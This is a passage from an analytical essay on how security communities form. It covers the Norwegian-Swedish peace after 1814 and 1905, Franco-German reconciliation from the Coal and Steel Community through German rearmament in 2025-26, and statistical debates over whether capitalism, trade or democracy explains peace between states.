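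The great powers ended this contest. Sweden lost Finland to Russia in 1809, and Russia, Britain and Prussia promised it Norway in return for joining the war against Napoleon. Denmark, Napoleon's ally, ceded Norway to Sweden in January 1814. Nobody had consulted the Norwegians, who wrote a constitution that spring and elected a Danish prince as king. Sweden attacked in late July. The war was over by 14 August, and Norway accepted the Swedish king but kept its constitution and parliament. No two Nordic states have fought each other since.

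Deutsch regarded the peace that followed as unintended. Ruth Hemstad disagrees in a chapter of Browning, Lehti and Strang's *Nordic Peace in Question*. She shows that the Swedish crown prince, the former French marshal Bernadotte, paid writers to spread the slogan "Peace on the Scandinavian Peninsula" across Europe. But he was using it to justify taking Norway against its will, so the slogan is better evidence of his skill at propaganda than of any wish for peace among Swedes and Danes. The transfer of Norway from Denmark to Sweden did most to end the wars between them, because it removed both the territory at stake and the Danish army's route into western Sweden.

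Friendlier feelings came later, with a movement of students and professors called Scandinavianism. In 1845 about 1,400 students met in Copenhagen, and a satirical magazine complained that all 247 speeches were about how Danes, Norwegians and Swedes used to disagree and were now good friends. In 1856 the Swedish king, Oscar I, told another student meeting that war between the Nordic brethren was inconceivable. Denmark relied too heavily on this friendship. Oscar's son Charles XV promised it an army against the Germans in 1863, but his ministers refused to send one, and Denmark lost Schleswig the next year. Thousands of Swedes and Norwegians did volunteer to fight for Denmark in its two wars over the duchy. By 1864 Danes were hoping for a Swedish army on their soil, and the old security dilemma between Denmark and Sweden had dissolved.

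Berg (2009), in *The Nineteenth Century Norwegian-Swedish Border*, argues that Deutsch was wrong to date the disarmament of that border to 1905, because the forts had closed by the early 1820s. Berg's dates are right, but the Norwegians had not chosen to disarm. The king Norway shared with Sweden appointed a Swedish official as governor, who commanded the Norwegian army and closed the forts. In 1821 the king sent Swedish troops into Norway to force concessions from its parliament. Shared rule suppressed the security dilemma, and nobody could know how Norwegians and Swedes would treat each other without a common king until they no longer had one.

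### Norway leaves Sweden, 1905

Norway ran its own internal affairs under the union with Sweden, but it came to resent sharing a king and a foreign policy. From 1901 it built new forts along the border. In 1904, while the two armies were preparing to fight each other in the south, their general staffs secretly agreed to defend the northern railway together if Russia attacked.

On 7 June 1905 the Norwegian parliament declared the union with Sweden over. The king, Oscar II, said at once that Sweden should not use force. Sweden would accept the separation but wanted Norway's new forts demolished. Over the summer both sides prepared extensively for war, and by September both had soldiers under arms. According to mid-September reports in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the dispute over the forts was raising tension and English newspapers were urging their foreign secretary to step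 in.

Delegates reached agreement at Karlstad, in Sweden, on 23 September. Each side gave something:

- **Forts.** As The Spectator reported in *The anticipations of a satisfactory settlement between Sweden and Norway*, Norway could keep the forts at Kongsvinger and some old works at Fredriksten, which mattered to national pride, but had to demolish the others near the border.
- **Neutral zone.** A strip about 15 kilometres wide on each side of the southern border became neutral.
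- **Arbitration.** Disputes would go to the arbitration court at The Hague, unless they touched on independence or vital interests.
- **Rivers.** Norway promised not to interfere with rivers that flow into Sweden, including one on which Swedish logging and hydroelectric power depended.

Historians disagree about how close Sweden and Norway came to war. Berg thinks war was out of the question, and gives much of the credit to Norway's concession on the rivers. Inger Hammar, in *Krig eller fred år 1905* ("War or peace in 1905"), objects that Swedes have forgotten the danger, and that anyone who mentions it now gets a mild smile. *War or peace?*, a Norwegian account written for the centenary, suggests how both could be partly right. The countries had no border dispute and no minorities to rescue, and conquering Norway would have ruined the common defence that was the union's main purpose. The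 real danger was an accident between two mobilised armies, which is close to Jervis's Stag Hunt, where fear is the only reason to attack. Britain had also signalled that it would disapprove of a war.

Relations between Norway and Sweden remained tense after the settlement. *Regjeringen Michelsen og Sverige 1905-1907*, a study of the Norwegian government of the day, finds sharp conflicts between them, contrary to the standard view that relations were cool but not hostile. Before arbitrators settled a dispute over a lobster ground in 1909, the two governments had exchanged military threats. They issued a joint declaration of neutrality in August 1914, but two years later the Swedish general staff was planning for a war against Russia, Britain and Norway together, according to 1914-1918-online's *Military and Strategy (Sweden)* (2017). Unlike the American exercises on Plan Red, this plan responded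 to a current concern, because Sweden was then in conflict with Britain over Sweden's rights as a neutral. Swedish officers' fear about Norway was British influence there.

This record supports the argument of *A Realist Stable Peace* (Ericson, 2000), which studies relations between Norway and Sweden from 1905 to 1940. By 1940 the two countries had come close to a peace in which neither expected even a threat from the other. Ericson argues that even democracies have to consider relative power when no authority stands above them, and that this peace makes no sense without the international balance around it. Many scholars would credit the peace to democracy, since Sweden became a full democracy in the same years, and Ericson agrees that it played a part. On this reading, the peace began for realist reasons, and a shared democratic identity developed within it.

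Realism alone would not explain why the peace survived so many changes in the balance of power. Germany was the strongest power in the Baltic in 1914, had lost a war by 1919, and occupied Norway in 1940. Norway and Sweden managed their security dilemma through the neutral zone and arbitration from 1905 until at least 1916. The dilemma had dissolved by 1948, when the two were discussing a joint defence, and most probably did so between the world wars. The two governments abolished the neutral zone only in 1993, agreeing in *Avtal med Norge om upphävande av konventionen den 26 oktober 1905* (Utrikesdepartementet, the Swedish foreign ministry, 1993) that it had lost its significance.

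### Two court cases and a failed alliance

The Åland Islands lie between Sweden and Finland, and nearly all the islanders spoke Swedish. When Finland became independent of Russia, about 7,000 of them petitioned to join Sweden. In February 1918 Sweden landed a battalion there to help remove the Russian garrison and the rival forces of Finland's civil war, and withdrew it the next month. Sweden and Finland took the dispute to the League of Nations, which in 1921 gave the islands to Finland, with guarantees for the Swedish language. A treaty later that year kept the islands free of fortifications, which met Sweden's main military concern. Wiberg concedes that a war over the islands so soon after 1918 would have badly damaged either government. But Sweden was strong enough to contest them, and it accepted their loss.

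In 1931 Norway claimed part of the east coast of Greenland, which Denmark regarded as its own. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Denmark in 1933, Norway gave up the claim, and neither country has reopened the case. The disputed area covered some 100,000 square miles, and Wiberg knows of no larger area that two states have left to an international court.

The Nordic states had less success when they tried to build an alliance. Sweden, Denmark and Norway discussed a defence union in 1948 and 1949, but the talks collapsed. Sweden wanted the union to be neutral, while the leading figures in Norway's governing party were interested only if it led towards the Western alliance that became NATO. Norway, Denmark and Iceland joined NATO, Sweden stayed out, and Finland had already signed a treaty of mutual assistance with the Soviet Union. If these neighbours had still feared each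 other, the split would have alarmed them, particularly the Swedes, who now had an American ally along their whole western border. Sweden instead coordinated its defence with NATO in secret, through Norway. The governments set up the Nordic Council in 1952 as a forum for members of their parliaments, but it has never had the power to bind the governments.

### What came first

The two cases took about the same length of time and followed much the same order, except that shared identity came early in Scandinavia and late in North America.

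| | United States and Canada | Norway and Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Last war | 1812–14 | 1814 |
| Border forts abandoned | 1870s | 1820s, then again after 1905 |
| Last known military threat or show of force by a government | 1903, when Roosevelt sent troops to Alaska | Between 1905 and 1909 |
| Wide public celebration of a shared identity | 1910s and 1920s | From the 1840s, but weaker in Norway |
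| Joint institutions | Boundary waters commission 1909, defence board 1940 | Nordic Council 1952 |

Institutions came too late to have caused either peace, with the partial exception of arbitration panels and courts. Both sets of countries used these from the start, and they let governments accept an unfavorable ruling without humiliation. They mattered more than the International Joint Commission, which has successfully settled disputes over boundary waters since 1909. All but four of the Commission's first 110 or so decisions were unanimous, but Canadians already thought war improbable by the time it began its work.

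Wealth and trade also came late. American exports to Canada grew from $44 million in 1876 to $800 million in 1920, mostly after the two countries disarmed the border. Until the First World War, each Nordic country did only about a tenth of its trade with the others. Norway and Sweden dissolved their customs union in 1896, nine years before they nearly went to war. Losing it may have made the quarrel worse, but the union cannot have kept the peace afterwards.

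The role of shared identity is harder to determine. English-speaking Canadians and Americans already shared a language when they fought in 1812, and Danes and Swedes shared a religion and spoke closely related languages through centuries of war, so shared language and religion cannot explain why the fighting stopped when it did. They may still have been necessary. The American belief that conquering Canada would be shameful rested on kinship, and the same people felt no such shame about Mexico. Scandinavianism was weakest among Norwegians, who suspected it was a Swedish plan to absorb them, and Norway and Sweden came closest to war. Finland is the nearest thing to a test without a common language, since most Finns speak a language unrelated to Swedish, but its educated class also spoke Swedish and its people were mostly Lutheran.

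## How did France and Germany stop being military rivals?

The United States and Canada took most of a century after their last war to stop preparing for another, as did Norway and Sweden. France and Germany took perhaps a quarter of that time, after three wars in seventy years. They also set up joint institutions early, while France still feared Germany. But American troops were in Germany throughout, so it is hard to tell whether the institutions or the troops ended the rivalry.

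### Defeat and occupation

In 1945 the Allies disbanded the German armed forces and split the country into four occupation zones, one of them French. There was no German army for the next ten years, but French leaders worried about a future one. They wanted to separate the Rhineland and the Ruhr, the coal and steel district that had armed Germany in both world wars, from the rest of the country. In 1947 France tied the Saar, a smaller coal district on its border, to its own economy. The same year France and Britain signed a treaty at Dunkirk, promising to help each other against a new German attack.

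Britain and the United States blocked the larger French plans because they wanted German industry to recover and help Western Europe withstand the Soviet Union. France settled for an International Ruhr Authority, which from 1949 divided the district's coal, coke and steel between German users and foreign buyers. West Germany gained its own government that year, and such controls were unlikely to last much beyond the occupation. The economic historian Alan Milward, whom Wæver quotes in his chapter of Adler and Barnett's volume, argued that French officials had to look further ahead than they otherwise would have because the German threat "simply would not go away".

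### What the Coal and Steel Community pooled

In 1943 Jean Monnet, who would run France's economic planning after the war, wrote that if Europe's states returned to full sovereignty they would protect themselves against each other, rebuild vast armies and live in fear again. On 9 May 1950 the foreign minister, Robert Schuman, announced a plan that Monnet and his staff had drafted. France and Germany would place all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, and other countries could join. According to the text on the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* page, this would make war between the two "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

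West Germany stood to gain equal treatment, since the new rules would bind French firms as well as German ones. France stood to gain secure access to Ruhr coal and a say over German steel that did not depend on the occupation. Schuman kept the old controls for the time being, promising that the High Authority would respect the Ruhr Authority's powers, and the other obligations the Allies had imposed on Germany, for as long as they remained in force.

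France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty in April 1951, and the High Authority began work on 10 August 1952, as it reported to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. "Pooled" can give the wrong idea, because nobody merged the mines and mills or changed who owned them. The six governments instead handed over the power to make rules for the market. The treaty, which a Luxembourg archive reproduces in English as CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), abolished tariffs, quotas, subsidies and discriminatory prices for coal and steel. The High Authority had nine members, no more than two from any country. They decided by majority vote and could not take instructions from any government. Several of their powers had some bearing on rearmament:

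| Matter | What the High Authority could do |
|---|---|
| Information | Demand figures from firms, have them checked, and fine a firm up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover for knowingly giving false ones |
| Investment | Require firms to submit their plans in advance. If a plan depended on forbidden subsidies, it could bar the firm from using any money but its own |
| Slump | Set production quotas, if the member governments' ministers agreed |
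| Shortage | Divide coal and steel among the member states wherever it was produced, if the ministers could not agree on how to do so |
| Mergers | Refuse permission for firms to combine |

Governments and firms could appeal to a court of seven judges. The ministers' voting rules also protected the two big producers, because a majority had to include a state with at least a fifth of the Community's output by value, which in practice meant France or West Germany.

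The Community let France and Germany verify by inspection that the other was keeping the agreement. French officials could expect to learn of a large expansion of German steelmaking before it happened, and German officials could expect the same of France. If Germany had left the Community or expelled its inspectors, France would have taken that as a warning. War was still materially possible, because a government bent on it could have seized the mills on its territory and sent the inspectors home. A firm with enough money of its own could also expand even if the High Authority disapproved.

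### The army France proposed and then rejected

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the American government asked for West German divisions to help defend Europe. France tried to apply Monnet's method to soldiers by proposing a European army with German units but no German general staff. In May 1952 the six Coal and Steel Community states signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, but the French National Assembly rejected it on 30 August 1954 by 319 votes to 264. Communist deputies opposed having any German soldiers, and Gaullists opposed giving up the French army. Many others worried that Germany would dominate the community because Britain had declined to join.

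By the end of the year the same Assembly had narrowly accepted something that looks worse from a French point of view, a German national army. The Paris agreements of October 1954 attached conditions to it:

- **Command.** West Germany joined NATO in May 1955 and put its combat forces under NATO's supreme commander, who has always been an American.
- **Weapons.** It promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It also agreed not to build long-range missiles, bombers or large warships unless its allies consented.
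- **Inspection.** An agency of the Western European Union, a new defence body that included Britain, could check German stocks and factories.
- **British troops.** Britain undertook to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the Continent.

In 1954, French deputies refused to accept German soldiers in an army that France would have shared mainly with Germany, but accepted them in an alliance led by the United States. The comparison is imperfect because the shared army would also have absorbed most of the French army in Europe. Still, it suggests that many French politicians were counting on the Americans and the British to restrain Germany.

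### The Saar and the Élysée Treaty

The Saar was the last territory in dispute. The 1951 treaty had counted its representatives in the Community's assembly among the French ones. In 1954 France and West Germany agreed to give it a European status, subject to a referendum. In October 1955 about two-thirds of Saar voters rejected the plan, which was widely seen as a vote for Germany. France, whose army had manned the Maginot Line along the same border twenty years earlier, accepted the result, and the Saar joined West Germany at the start of 1957. In return France received coal deliveries, a period of economic transition and German help in making the Moselle navigable for its steel industry.

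Charles de Gaulle and Konrad Adenauer signed the Élysée Treaty in January 1963. It committed the French president and the German chancellor to meet at least twice a year, and their foreign and defence ministers to meet every three months. The two governments were to consult each other before every important decision on foreign policy. Their armies would exchange personnel and work towards common doctrines, and a new office would run large youth exchanges between the two countries.

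De Gaulle also hoped that the treaty would draw West Germany away from the United States. West German politicians thought they had to choose between French and American protection and chose the American, so the Bundestag ratified the treaty only after adding a preamble that reaffirmed NATO and close partnership with Washington. De Gaulle was annoyed, and is said to have remarked that treaties, like young girls and roses, last as long as they last.

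### The American pacifier

The preamble fits an argument that Josef Joffe, a German journalist, made in 1984 in "Europe's American Pacifier". Joffe reasoned that European neighbours had become rivals because each state had to provide for its own defence, and that the rivalry lost its cause once the United States took over that job. The Cato Institute's *Reaping What We've Sown in Europe* sums up his argument as a claim that Europe's recurring problem goes away for as long as the pacifier stays in.

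Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, drew on Joffe's article and called the United States a "night watchman". American forces protected Western Europe from the Soviet Union and also guaranteed that no member of the European Community would attack another. France did not have to fear a rearming Germany, because the American troops stationed there kept Germany from attacking anyone. France could then stop worrying about whether Germany was gaining more from their trade. In this account, the Coal and Steel Community and the common market were possible only because the United States had already provided security.

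The United States did not plan its large military commitment to Europe. According to Reason's *Standing Guard Over Europe*, it had about 100,000 occupation troops in Germany when the Senate ratified the NATO treaty in 1949, and it intended to bring them home after a peace treaty. By the end of 1951 it had 300,000 troops in Europe. The National Interest's *Why America Prefers a Weak and Peaceful Europe* reports that more than ten million Americans were stationed in Germany between 1950 and 2000.

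Joffe and Mearsheimer credit American protection, which explains the 1950s well. American troops were in Germany before the Schuman Declaration, and France accepted a German army only under an American commander. But one of the two wars Mearsheimer counts in Europe between 1945 and 1990 was the 1974 war in Cyprus between Greece and Turkey, both members of NATO. Half a century later, Greece and Turkey still prepare to fight each other. American protection may have kept their wars short, but it did not end their rivalry, so it cannot fully explain why France and Germany stopped being rivals. The Americans did keep far more troops in Germany than in either Greece or Turkey. France and Germany had also settled their border, which Greece and Turkey still have not done.

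### Reunification as a test

Mearsheimer also predicted that if both superpowers left Europe, Western European states would again view each other with fear and suspicion, as they had for centuries. Europe would probably be less violent than it had been from 1900 to 1945, but substantially more violent than during the Cold War. He thought Germany might use force against Poland, Czechoslovakia or even Austria. He recommended that the United States not leave completely and that Germany get a secure nuclear deterrent.

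German reunification looked like the start of such a test. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and within a year one state of about 80 million people had replaced two. Fear of a united Germany had a long history. In 1966 the novelist François Mauriac joked that he loved Germany so much that he was glad there were two of them, a line recalled by Rößler, Georgi and colleagues in *Наращивание потенциала бундесвера. Кто боится Германии?* ("The Bundeswehr's build-up: who is afraid of Germany?"), a 2026 *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* article in Russian translation. Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist who answered Mearsheimer with a more hopeful forecast, wrote in *Primed for Peace* that many people thought, but rarely said openly, that Germany had behaved well since 1945 largely because it was not free to behave badly.

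Margaret Thatcher told Mikhail Gorbachev in September 1989 that Britain did not want a united Germany. By her own account, she showed François Mitterrand, the French president, a map of Germany's past borders that December. Mitterrand was also worried, especially because Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, had announced a plan for unity without consulting him and had avoided clearly promising to respect the Polish border.

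The British and French response to these fears is more informative. Neither country moved forces or looked for a military ally against Germany. Mitterrand pressed Kohl to commit to a common European currency, which would bind Germany more tightly, and Thatcher tried and failed to slow reunification. Both countries then signed the Treaty on the Final Settlement with Respect to Germany in Moscow on 12 September 1990, along with the two German states, the United States and the Soviet Union. Germany accepted its existing borders as final. It gave up the manufacture, possession and control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which ruled out Mearsheimer's recommendation a few months after he had published it. It also agreed to limit its armed forces to 370,000 people, when West Germany alone had nearly half a million. The limit mattered most to the Soviet Union, and Kohl had settled it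 with Gorbachev in July.

In 1990, French leaders mainly feared German influence. They worried that Germany would dominate Europe's economy, neglect its partners, and perhaps reopen the question of its border with Poland, but they did not plan for a German invasion.

### What the decades since 1990 can show

The test that Mearsheimer had described never took place, because the United States stayed and NATO expanded. He admitted this in *Why Is Europe Peaceful Today* (Mearsheimer 2010), a lecture for the twentieth anniversary of the fall of the Berlin Wall. He now argued that the American presence explained the peace since 1989 as well. He said nobody could know whether he or his critics were right until American troops had left completely and NATO had disbanded.

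This is too pessimistic about the evidence, because one of his 1990 predictions did not depend on an American departure, and it was wrong. He expected a united Germany to reject an alliance meant partly to keep it in line, but Germany stayed in NATO and supported its enlargement.

The United States also cut its troops in Europe from more than 300,000 in the late 1980s to about 65,000 by the mid-2010s. If American power had been suppressing a rivalry between France and Germany, Germany should have built up its forces to the treaty limit as that power shrank, or France should have kept a large army in case it did. Instead, the German armed forces shrank to about 180,000, half of what the treaty allowed, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. France withdrew most of its soldiers from Germany in the 1990s and had ended its own conscription by 2001.

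France had built its own nuclear weapons partly because it doubted American promises, yet it took no precautions against Germany when the United States cut its garrison by three-quarters. A state that relies on a guarantor it cannot control usually takes at least small precautions after a cut that large. A defender of the pacifier theory can fairly reply that a small American garrison carries the same guarantee as a large one, since an attack on either would bring in the United States. The partial withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than a complete one would be.

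### German rearmament in 2025 and 2026

Germany is now rearming in a way that would alarm its neighbours if the rivalry were still alive. In March 2025 it loosened the debt limit in its constitution to pay for defence. Conesa, Iwaniuk and Jacqué, in *Европа опасается возвращения Германии к статусу военной державы* ("Europe fears Germany's return to the status of a military power"), a *Le Monde* article in Russian translation, report that Germany's defence budget will reach €152 billion by 2029, or 3.5 per cent of GDP, up from 2.3 per cent in 2025. The German government wants the strongest conventional army in Europe. It plans to have about 260,000 active soldiers by the mid-2030s, still well below the 1990 ceiling.

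Reactions differ by country. According to a German defence analyst whom Conesa and colleagues interviewed, people in Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands are pleased. Lithuania, which Germany occupied in 1941, is hosting a German brigade at its own request. France is more uneasy. iDNES.cz's *Vojensky silné Německo děsí Francouze. Strach májí i ze sílící strany AFD* ("A militarily strong Germany frightens the French"), a Czech account of a Bloomberg story, reported that the French MEP François-Xavier Bellamy said in January 2026 that Germany could push France aside. For decades Germany had the stronger economy and France the stronger army, and a German lead in both would end that bargain. French arms firms may also lose important orders.

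Electoral politics has worsened the unease. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party friendly to Moscow that wants Germany to leave the European Union, led German polls in September 2026. That month Mint's *Germany’s military rebuild is making its neighbours nervous*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted Jean-Luc Mélenchon, then second in polls for the 2027 French presidential election. He said that as president he would tell the Germans that building Europe's largest conventional army was not a good idea. Karol Nawrocki, Poland's nationalist president, said Germany did not need Hitler to be anti-Polish. One of the AfD's leaders has suggested that Poland might be a threat to Germany, and another has called eastern Germany "central Germany", which some Polish politicians heard as a claim to land that Germany lost in 1945.

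The Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in 2011 that he feared German power less than German inactivity. In January 2026 he repeated that he was more worried about German reluctance to rearm than about the German army, as long as Germany stayed in NATO and the European Union. In September, according to Mint, he warned that Poles had not forgotten the danger of a German army controlled by a far-right party friendly to Russia. These statements are consistent because he trusts Germany as it is now, but not as it might become under an AfD government.

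Some of the complaints are older than the AfD's lead and do not come from a fear of attack. Almost two-thirds of German military spending in 2025 went to German firms, and Berlin recently left joint weapons projects with France and the Netherlands worth billions of euros. Rößler and colleagues find that the build-up no longer causes the old kind of fear, but that neighbours object to a lack of coordination and worry that Germany will again grow too close to Russia. Camille Grand, a former NATO official, thinks some of the criticism is exaggerated, because Germany spent $400 billion less on defence after 1990 than NATO's target required. i24NEWS's *German rearmament raises European concerns; Berlin tries to reassure neighbors* (2026) reports that Friedrich Merz's government is counting on European defence cooperation to keep the build-up from dividing Europe. Liana Fix, of the Council on Foreign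 Relations in Washington, would like Germany to buy weapons jointly and set up joint commands inside NATO, an approach similar to Monnet's.

### Suppressed first, dissolved later

Most likely, the United States suppressed the security dilemma between France and Germany in the 1950s, and the dilemma dissolved under American protection some time afterwards. The votes of 1954 are good evidence that it was suppressed, but it is harder to say when it dissolved. In 1974 France deployed nuclear missiles with a range of about 120 kilometres, which from French soil could reach little but West Germany. West German politicians complained that France would be fighting the Soviet army on their territory, not that France was threatening them, which suggests that the old fear had already gone.

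The political scientist Norrin Ripsman has turned this order of events into a general theory. Kulkova, who applies it to the Western Balkans, summarises it as two phases, in which power and outside pressure first pacify a region, and democracy, trade and institutions then make the peace last. Wæver similarly separates what started the Western European peace from what has supported it since. He emphasises that NATO changed the armies themselves, which Joffe's argument leaves out. Officers who had spent their careers in joint commands, exercises and exchanges became used to showing each other their plans, and the military stopped being the nationalist lobby it had been before 1945. If so, the American presence helped to produce a peace that may no longer depend on it.

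The Australian scholar Hedley Bull disputed the second phase during the Cold War. He argued that it was wishful thinking to say that war between Western European nations could not happen again, because their habit of cooperation had developed under American power and a Soviet threat. The habit survived the end of the Soviet threat in 1991, which counts against that part of his argument.

The other half may soon face a better test than it did in the 1990s. The United States is planning to reduce its role in Europe while Germany rearms, so conditions are closer to Mearsheimer's 1990 scenario than ever. Because an army takes years to build, if France or Poland thought that only the Americans were restraining Germany, they would have to start preparing before the Americans left. They might plan to defend the Rhine or the Oder, gather intelligence on German units, or quietly look for allies against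 Berlin. Neither is known to have done so. Poland spends 4.8 per cent of its GDP on defence, but it is arming against Russia. Historians could also look for French staff plans from the 1960s to the 1980s that treated West Germany as a possible enemy. If they found serious ones, the dilemma dissolved later than the missile quarrel suggests, or has not dissolved at all.

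## Did wealth and trade produce these zones of peace?

Western Europe and North America are rich as well as peaceful, and the countries within each region trade heavily with each other. Kant wrote in 1795 that the spirit of commerce cannot coexist with war, and many scholars since have thought that wealth or trade explains such peace. The First World War broke out between powers that traded closely, which badly damaged the idea. But commerce might prevent war in several ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

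### Four ways commerce might prevent war

Conquest brings in less when a country's wealth lies in skills and firms. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 for its oil, which could not be moved out of reach, but if an army seized Zurich, the bankers and most of the money would be gone. The political scientist Stephen Brooks adds that captured factories are of little use if they depend on parts and designs from other countries. Peter Liberman, another political scientist, disagrees in part, because Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial economies it occupied. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, has extended the case against conquest to a future in which AI makes goods too cheap to be worth fighting over.

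War also destroys trade, so countries that trade a lot have more to lose by fighting. Richard Cobden made this case in the nineteenth century, and Norman Angell made it again shortly before the First World War. But the loss is small if each side can easily buy and sell elsewhere. James Morrow pointed out that the prospect of losing trade can also make conflict more likely, because a state that knows its partner is reluctant to fight may press harder. In 2021 Mariya Grinberg found that states often keep trading with their enemies during a war, so leaders may expect to lose less than Cobden and Angell assumed.

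Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer proposed in 2001 that open financial markets might help by letting states show resolve without force. If a leader threatens war, investors take their money out of the country. A leader who keeps threatening anyway accepts an economic loss that a bluffer would avoid, so the other side can see that the threat is serious and make concessions before fighting starts. This signal shows how much a state is willing to suffer, but not that its aims are peaceful.

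People in rich countries may have more to lose from a war. They own homes and pensions, and can get richer without taking anything from a neighbouring country. This probably makes them less willing to fight a country of similar strength. It does less to restrain them in distant wars against weak opponents, which a professional army can fight with little effect on most voters' lives.

If trade only made war more expensive and signals clearer, it would manage a security dilemma, as deterrence does, without dissolving it. A Belgian general who trusted the Dutch army only because the Netherlands needed Belgian customers would still have to watch for a fall in Dutch exports to Belgium. To dissolve the dilemma, trade would have to change what people want or what they fear.

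### Gartzke's capitalist peace

*The Capitalist Peace* (Gartzke, 2007) makes the best-known statistical case that markets promote peace. Gartzke studied pairs of states year by year from 1950 to 1992. His main outcome was whether a pair began a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force, and he also looked at wars. He measured financial openness by government restrictions on moving money across borders, development by income per head, and shared interests by votes in the United Nations. For most measures, he used the score of the less open, poorer or less democratic state in the pair, reasoning that the less restrained state is more likely to start a dispute.

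Gartzke found that pairs of states with open financial markets had fewer disputes, as did pairs with similar interests. After accounting for both factors, he found no clear effect of democracy and concluded that markets explain the peace usually credited to it.

Gartzke found that rich neighbours had fewer disputes than poor ones, but among states far apart, wealth went with more disputes. He argued that rich states lose interest in taking land, while their wealth lets them send forces a long way to get their preferred policies. Wealth would therefore reduce fighting over territory but not conflict in general. This still helps explain security communities, because most consist of neighbours that once fought over land.

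Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, re-examined the test and found three faults:

- **Missing cases.** Gartzke's tests left out certain communist countries and everything before 1966. The figures on openness come from the International Monetary Fund, which the Soviet Union never joined, so a test that needs them loses some of the most hostile pairs of the Cold War.
- **Regional controls.** Gartzke allowed for differences between regions. Democracies cluster in a few regions, so this can hide part of their effect.
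- **Time.** Gartzke made the wrong allowance for how the risk of a dispute changes over time.

Dafoe concluded that the link between democracy and peace remains one of the strongest in the study of international relations. He disputes the claim that markets account for the democratic peace, but his argument is compatible with markets having some effect of their own.

Later work supports him. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) used a method that statisticians developed in the 1950s to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. The method calculates how closely another factor would have to be correlated with democracy to account for the whole effect. Financial openness met that threshold only for disputes during the 1980s, and only with Gartzke's own definition of a democratic pair.

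A simpler objection is that nearly every significant open economy from 1970 to 1995 belonged to the American security system. *Commercial Peace Update* (2005), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, took up a reader's comment about similar data on economic freedom from those years. Greece and Turkey came close to war several times, and the reader thought they backed off because they feared the United States, not the financial markets. Statistical controls cannot easily separate the effect of open markets from that of American protection when the same countries had both.

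### Mousseau's version: contracts between strangers

Michael Mousseau thinks these zones of peace result from how people make a living, not from free trade or small government. Mousseau, Orsun and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of economy in *Capitalism and Peace*. In one, people depend on patrons, relatives or party bosses, who hand out jobs and favours in return for loyalty. In the other, people mostly deal with strangers through contracts and rely on the state to enforce them impartially.

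Mousseau argues that people who depend on contracts benefit when anyone else in the market gets richer, including foreigners. They reward governments for growth, and politicians gain little by stirring up quarrels abroad. Contract-based countries also have no reason to worry if another grows faster. Leaders in patronage economies, by contrast, have to keep taking from one group to pay another, and a foreign enemy helps them hold their supporters together. Of the theories in this section, Mousseau's comes closest to explaining why a security dilemma would dissolve, since he claims that contract-based countries want each other to do well.

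Mousseau and colleagues use life insurance to measure reliance on contracts. Customers pay in advance and the firm pays out only after they die, so they must trust the courts to punish a firm that cheats. The outcome they study is the start of an international crisis, in which leaders see a threat to basic values, have limited time to respond and think fighting has become more likely. This suits the study of security communities better than a measure of fighting alone, because it includes what leaders fear. The sample has more than 320,000 observations from 1961 to 2001, each covering one pair of states in one year.

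In the table below, a negative number means fewer crises. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is in brackets. Each figure adjusts for distance, relative power and other basic differences.

| Measure (lower score in the pair) | Ignoring contracts | Allowing for contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.10 (0.03) | −0.05 (0.04) |
| Trade as a share of output | −1.14 (0.33) | −0.44 (0.27) |
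| Financial openness | −0.18 (0.05) | −0.08 (0.05) |
| Wealth, from energy use per head | −0.05 (0.18) | +0.62 (0.16) |

The estimated effects of democracy, trade and openness each shrink by at least half when the model also includes contracts, and none is then clearly different from zero, while the effect of contracts persists. In the model with democracy, doubling the insurance figure of the less contract-based country was associated with roughly a quarter lower odds of a crisis.

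The last row is the most relevant to wealth. Wealth had no visible effect by itself, and among countries with similar reliance on contracts, richer pairs had more crises. Mousseau and colleagues explain that most rich countries without many contracts were oil exporters or communist states, such as Saudi Arabia and the Soviet Union. They measured wealth by energy use because national income overlaps too much with the insurance figure. Energy use is an odd measure, because it makes a country with many steelworks look richer than its people are.

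That overlap weakens the theory's evidence. The World Bank's insurance data covered only 64 of 157 countries, and the rest were estimated from consumption, investment, energy use, region and whether a country was communist or depended on oil. These estimates match the known figures very closely, but for most countries "contracts" in effect measures how rich and market-based the economy is. Thorsten Beck and Ian Webb, who compiled the data, found that life insurance depends mainly on income, inflation and banking, and that the rule of law does not explain the differences between countries.

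In a reply to Mousseau and colleagues, Dafoe and the political scientist Bruce Russett pointed out that "not clearly different from zero" does not mean zero. Taken at face value, the reduced estimate for democracy still implies that the odds of a crisis between two fairly democratic states are about half those between two fairly autocratic ones. They also objected that the model estimates the effect of both countries in a pair becoming more democratic at once. The more usual question is what happens if only the less democratic one changes, and in that case the estimate goes back to about −0.10 and is statistically significant.

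Mousseau and colleagues answered with a different measure of how far apart two governments are, and democracy again fell short of statistical significance. They also showed that adding contracts reduces democracy's estimated effect by more than chance would explain. They calculate that contracts account for about two-fifths to two-thirds of that effect, depending on how they define democracy, which leaves room for democracy to matter as well.

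Mousseau's most striking finding is that no two contract-based economies have ever had a dispute in which a soldier died, while democracies without such economies had ten. Dafoe and Russett observe that the groups differ in size, with about 36,000 yearly observations of democratic pairs but only about 11,000 of contract-based pairs. After adjusting for size, we would expect about four deadly disputes in the contract-based group, so finding none is probably not luck. But the most fully democratic pairs, a group of almost the same size, had none either. About three-quarters of contract-based countries had the top democracy score, so we cannot tell from these data whether contract-based economies or full democracy explains the peace.

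### Copeland and the trade a state expects

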